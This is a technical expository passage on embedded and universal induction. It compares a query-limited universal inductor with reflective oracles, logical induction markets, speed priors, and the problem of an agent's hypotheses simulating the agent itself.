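The oracle only answers queries of the form "Is ρ(b|h) greater than p?", where ρ(b|h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h) is the mixture's probability that the bit b follows the history h. It must answer yes if ρ(b|h) is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if they are equal. The machines in the mixture can also query the oracle, so ρ and the oracle's answers depend on each other.

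Before each bit, a permitted machine must compute, without using the oracle, how many queries it may make for that bit. The paper's proof that the oracle exists depends on this limit, and a small mixture shows what can go wrong without it.

Suppose the mixture ρ contains two machines, each with weight 1/2. The first prints a fair coin flip. The second, R, queries an oracle for whether ρ(1), the probability that the first bit is 1, is above 1/2. R repeats the query until the oracle returns no, then prints 1. If the oracle always returns yes, R never prints anything, so ρ(1) is 1/4 and the correct answer is no. If the oracle sometimes returns no, R eventually prints 1 with probability 1, so ρ(1) is 3/4 and the correct answer is yes. Therefore, no oracle can always answer this query correctly.

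Now suppose R may query the oracle only once, and hangs if the answer is yes. If the oracle answers yes half the time, then ρ(1) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is exactly the threshold at which random answers are allowed. If R may query it up to ten times, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.933, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 1/2.

If the number of oracle queries is limited, a small change in the oracle's answer probabilities causes only a small change in ρ(h). The ratio ρ(hb)/ρ(h) also changes continuously, because some machine prints h without querying the oracle, which keeps ρ(h) away from zero. The fixed-point theorem used for reflective oracles then guarantees that a consistent set of answers exists.

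A reflective oracle doesn't need this restriction on the machines. If it always answers yes in the example, R hangs, and the oracle can assign the missing probability to the output 1, which makes yes the correct answer. The reflective universal inductor doesn't reassign missing probability, so it needs the restriction.

### What the inductor gains and loses

The inductor belongs to the class of machines it mixes over, because a single machine can choose a machine M with probability w_M and then run it for the whole sequence. The choosing machine keeps its memory from one bit to the next, so it chooses only once and never has to sample from a ratio. The class also contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, since machines in it need not make any queries. The mixture therefore dominates the ordinary universal prior.

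*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disagrees with the reflective-oracle approach mainly about the missing probability. It objects that a reflective oracle distributes this probability without regard to the complexity of the machines, but concedes that this matters little for predicting computable environments. In its own agents, the missing probability can be interpreted as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist.

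Both approaches allow complexity weights or any other positive lower semicomputable weights. But the inductor's oracle answers queries about a single mixture, so all agents using it have the same prior, whereas agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle. The paper also leaves open whether a choice of weights determines a unique inductor. If it doesn't, players would have to share both a prior and an oracle, which is a stronger assumption than sharing a reflective oracle.

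The limit on questions also restricts planning. An agent can estimate any one of the mixture's predictions to within 1/1000 by asking ten questions. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, the next ten steps can go about a million ways, so the agent can calculate in advance how many questions it needs to compare its options approximately. An exact comparison may take infinitely many questions, so the paper uses agents that look k steps ahead and accept an error of ε. It proves that universes containing such agents are in the class.

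If k grows without limit and ε shrinks to zero, several of these agents eventually all have policies that are nearly optimal according to their own beliefs. But for every fixed k, the paper constructs a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to a best response to its beliefs, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. This result covers Self-AIXI, which looks only one step ahead, and refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition on untaken actions holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

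No program can compute the inductor's oracle. If one could, it could also estimate ρ by binary search, but no estimable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and the proof relies on a search that rejects every wrong candidate after finitely many steps. That search does not carry over directly to the inductor, because showing that ρ(b|h) is above a threshold requires an upper bound on ρ(h), and missing probability can keep such bounds too high forever. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether any oracle for the inductor is limit computable.

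### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does not use an oracle. The method assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about what a program will print. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and each day an ordinary program calculates a new set of probabilities.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a rough definition of a logical inductor as a market in which no polynomial-time trading strategy with finite risk tolerance can earn unbounded profits. A polynomial-time strategy takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number, and finite risk tolerance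 limits how much the strategy can lose.

Suppose exactly one of two sentences is true, but nobody has proved which, and each has a price of 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and later pay out $1. If such opportunities kept arising in a pattern the trader could recognise quickly, its profits would grow without limit. The two prices must therefore come to add up to about $1, even before anyone proves which sentence is true.

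The program sets the prices by combining more and more traders into one. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the combined trader has no profitable trade. Kosoy's market for incomplete models relies on a similar argument.

### Dominance that arrives only in the limit

To predict a sequence, we can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language and read bₙ as "the nth bit is 1". The axioms say nothing about these symbols. Let P_∞(x) be the limit of the prices for the sentence that the sequence begins with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 with

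P_∞(x) > C · M(x) for every string x.

However, M does not dominate P_∞. Suppose the nth bit encodes whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences consistent with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. If M did the same, a machine with random bits would have a positive chance of printing consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, which is impossible. P_∞ is a proper measure and limit computable, but no program can approximate it from below.

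The prices on any single day do not dominate M. Only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on a given day, so all sufficiently long strings have probability zero. The definition also guarantees nothing about a particular day, since one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor.

Sterkenburg's objection to stopping the approximation of M also applies here. Using the price on a day fixed in advance to forecast the next bit gives a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument yields a computable sequence that it fails to learn. The limit prices can still dominate M because corrections to the forecasts can continue indefinitely.

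A sentence can refer to its own price, for example "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents", with a new version for each day. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and buyers would profit. If it were clearly above, sellers would profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no polynomial-time trader can reliably profit by predicting which side of 80 cents it will fall on. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction on this kind of question by answering at random, whereas here small variations in the price are enough. After day n, the sentence is easy to decide by calculating what the price was.

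Other theorems cover a logical inductor's more ordinary beliefs about itself. It learns to describe its own current prices accurately for any series of questions that a program can write down quickly. Its current probability for a sentence also comes to equal the probability it expects to assign later. Roughly, if it learned that it would later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it would already consider it at least 95% likely.

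Logical induction therefore shows that a predictor can learn about itself without belonging to its own hypothesis class. It has no such class, but the sentences it prices can describe the program that sets the prices. It doesn't assume complexity weights either, but its criterion implies that any sentence the axioms do not refute has a limit price of at least a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the sentence's complexity.

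Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor. It also doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. A logical inductor learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will find nothing within any computable number of steps, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists. Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general statement should become certain of it. No computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can do this.

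### Giving slow programs less weight

Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative to M. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)/t(p, x), with the sum running over all programs p that print x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps contributes 2^(−10) to M but 2^(−20) to S_Kt. Schmidhuber's version, S_Fast, also counts the length twice, so the same program contributes about 2^(−30).

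These priors are estimable because slow programs can contribute only a limited amount. We can approximate S_Fast in phases, where phase i runs every program of length n ≤ i for 2^(i−n) steps. After phase k, the remaining phases add at most 2^(−k). Ten phases take 18,434 steps and leave an error below 1/1000. For S_Kt, the bound on the remainder shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so the same method would need more than 10^300 steps to reach the same error. Longer strings have much smaller probabilities, so they need more precision. The known methods take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt.

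Computable speed priors have weaker loss bounds than M. If a program of 1,000 bits prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps, the total log-loss of S_Kt is at most 1,000 + 2 log n bits. That is about 1,020 bits after a thousand symbols and 1,040 after a million, whereas the bound for M stays at 1,000. Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors, S_Kt and S_Fast, make at most logarithmically many errors on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. S_Kt also has a useful bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. For S_Fast, the same proof allows an extra bit of loss for every coin flip, and Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds.

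Speed priors thus make a program's weight depend on its running time as well as its length, but they do not solve the membership problem. By the diagonal argument, no program can approximate S_Kt in polynomial time. If one could, a program could also print, in polynomial time, a sequence that S_Kt always predicts wrongly, which would contradict the bound on S_Kt's errors. Filan and colleagues conclude that, for the same reason, M and the speed priors all lie outside the classes they can predict.

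A slower program can still print the troublesome sequence, and the speed prior gives that program some weight. But if printing n bits takes 4^n steps, the loss bound for that program grows by two bits per symbol, whereas guessing at random loses only one bit per symbol.

One could instead fix a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a polynomial-time predictor by Vladimir Vovk that learns every source within a chosen polynomial time limit and a limit on program length. It may fail to learn sources that need more time, and the diagonal argument shows that the predictor must exceed that time limit.

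### Can a hypothesis simulate the agent that considers it?

Suppose an agent runs every self-delimiting program of up to l bits for t steps. There can be 2^l such programs, so the agent needs about 2^l·t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10^12 steps. At a billion steps per second, the full run takes about 17 minutes, and each program runs for a thousandth of a second.

The agent's own program might be shorter than 20 bits in a suitable language, so it could be among the hypotheses. But each hypothesis gets only a million steps, enough to reproduce the agent's work on just one of its 1,048,576 programs. Allowing each hypothesis more time doesn't help, because the agent's running time grows by the same factor. With l = 30, the agent needs about a billion times as many steps as any hypothesis gets.

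Participants in a forum discussion disagreed about how serious this problem is. One thought that a system with limited resources should eventually be able to consider any computable hypothesis, including a model of itself. It would need approximations and a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations it has not done. But the agent it had to predict would be no smarter than itself, so self-modelling might not be a separate problem.

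Another participant replied that reflective oracles solve much of the problem for agents with unlimited resources but have no obvious counterpart for limited ones. With a reflective oracle, even a simple agent can look up the action probabilities of a much more sophisticated one. For limited agents, one has to explain how a hypothesis that runs for t steps can provide useful information about a calculation that takes 2^l·t steps. The agent also cannot avoid the difficulty by learning to predict the world without modelling itself. If some feature of its own program affected the outcome, it might not discover this until it had run that part of the program.

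The two eventually agreed that the underlying difficulty is logical uncertainty, or equivalently, how to reason about a larger calculation using a smaller one. The second participant knew of no part of the self-prediction problem that falls outside this description. A third participant suggested that a theory of optimal predictors, which studies the best possible estimates under limited resources, could take the place of reflective oracles here. The theory would be a tool for analysis, not an algorithm that an agent could run.

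The calculation with 2^l·t rules out complete simulation but not useful estimates. For example, one can know without running a program that it will print an even number. Logical induction goes further by learning to forecast long calculations, including its own future prices, before it could carry them out. But its theorems don't establish how long this learning takes, so they don't show that a hypothesis that runs for a million steps could usefully predict an agent that runs for a trillion.
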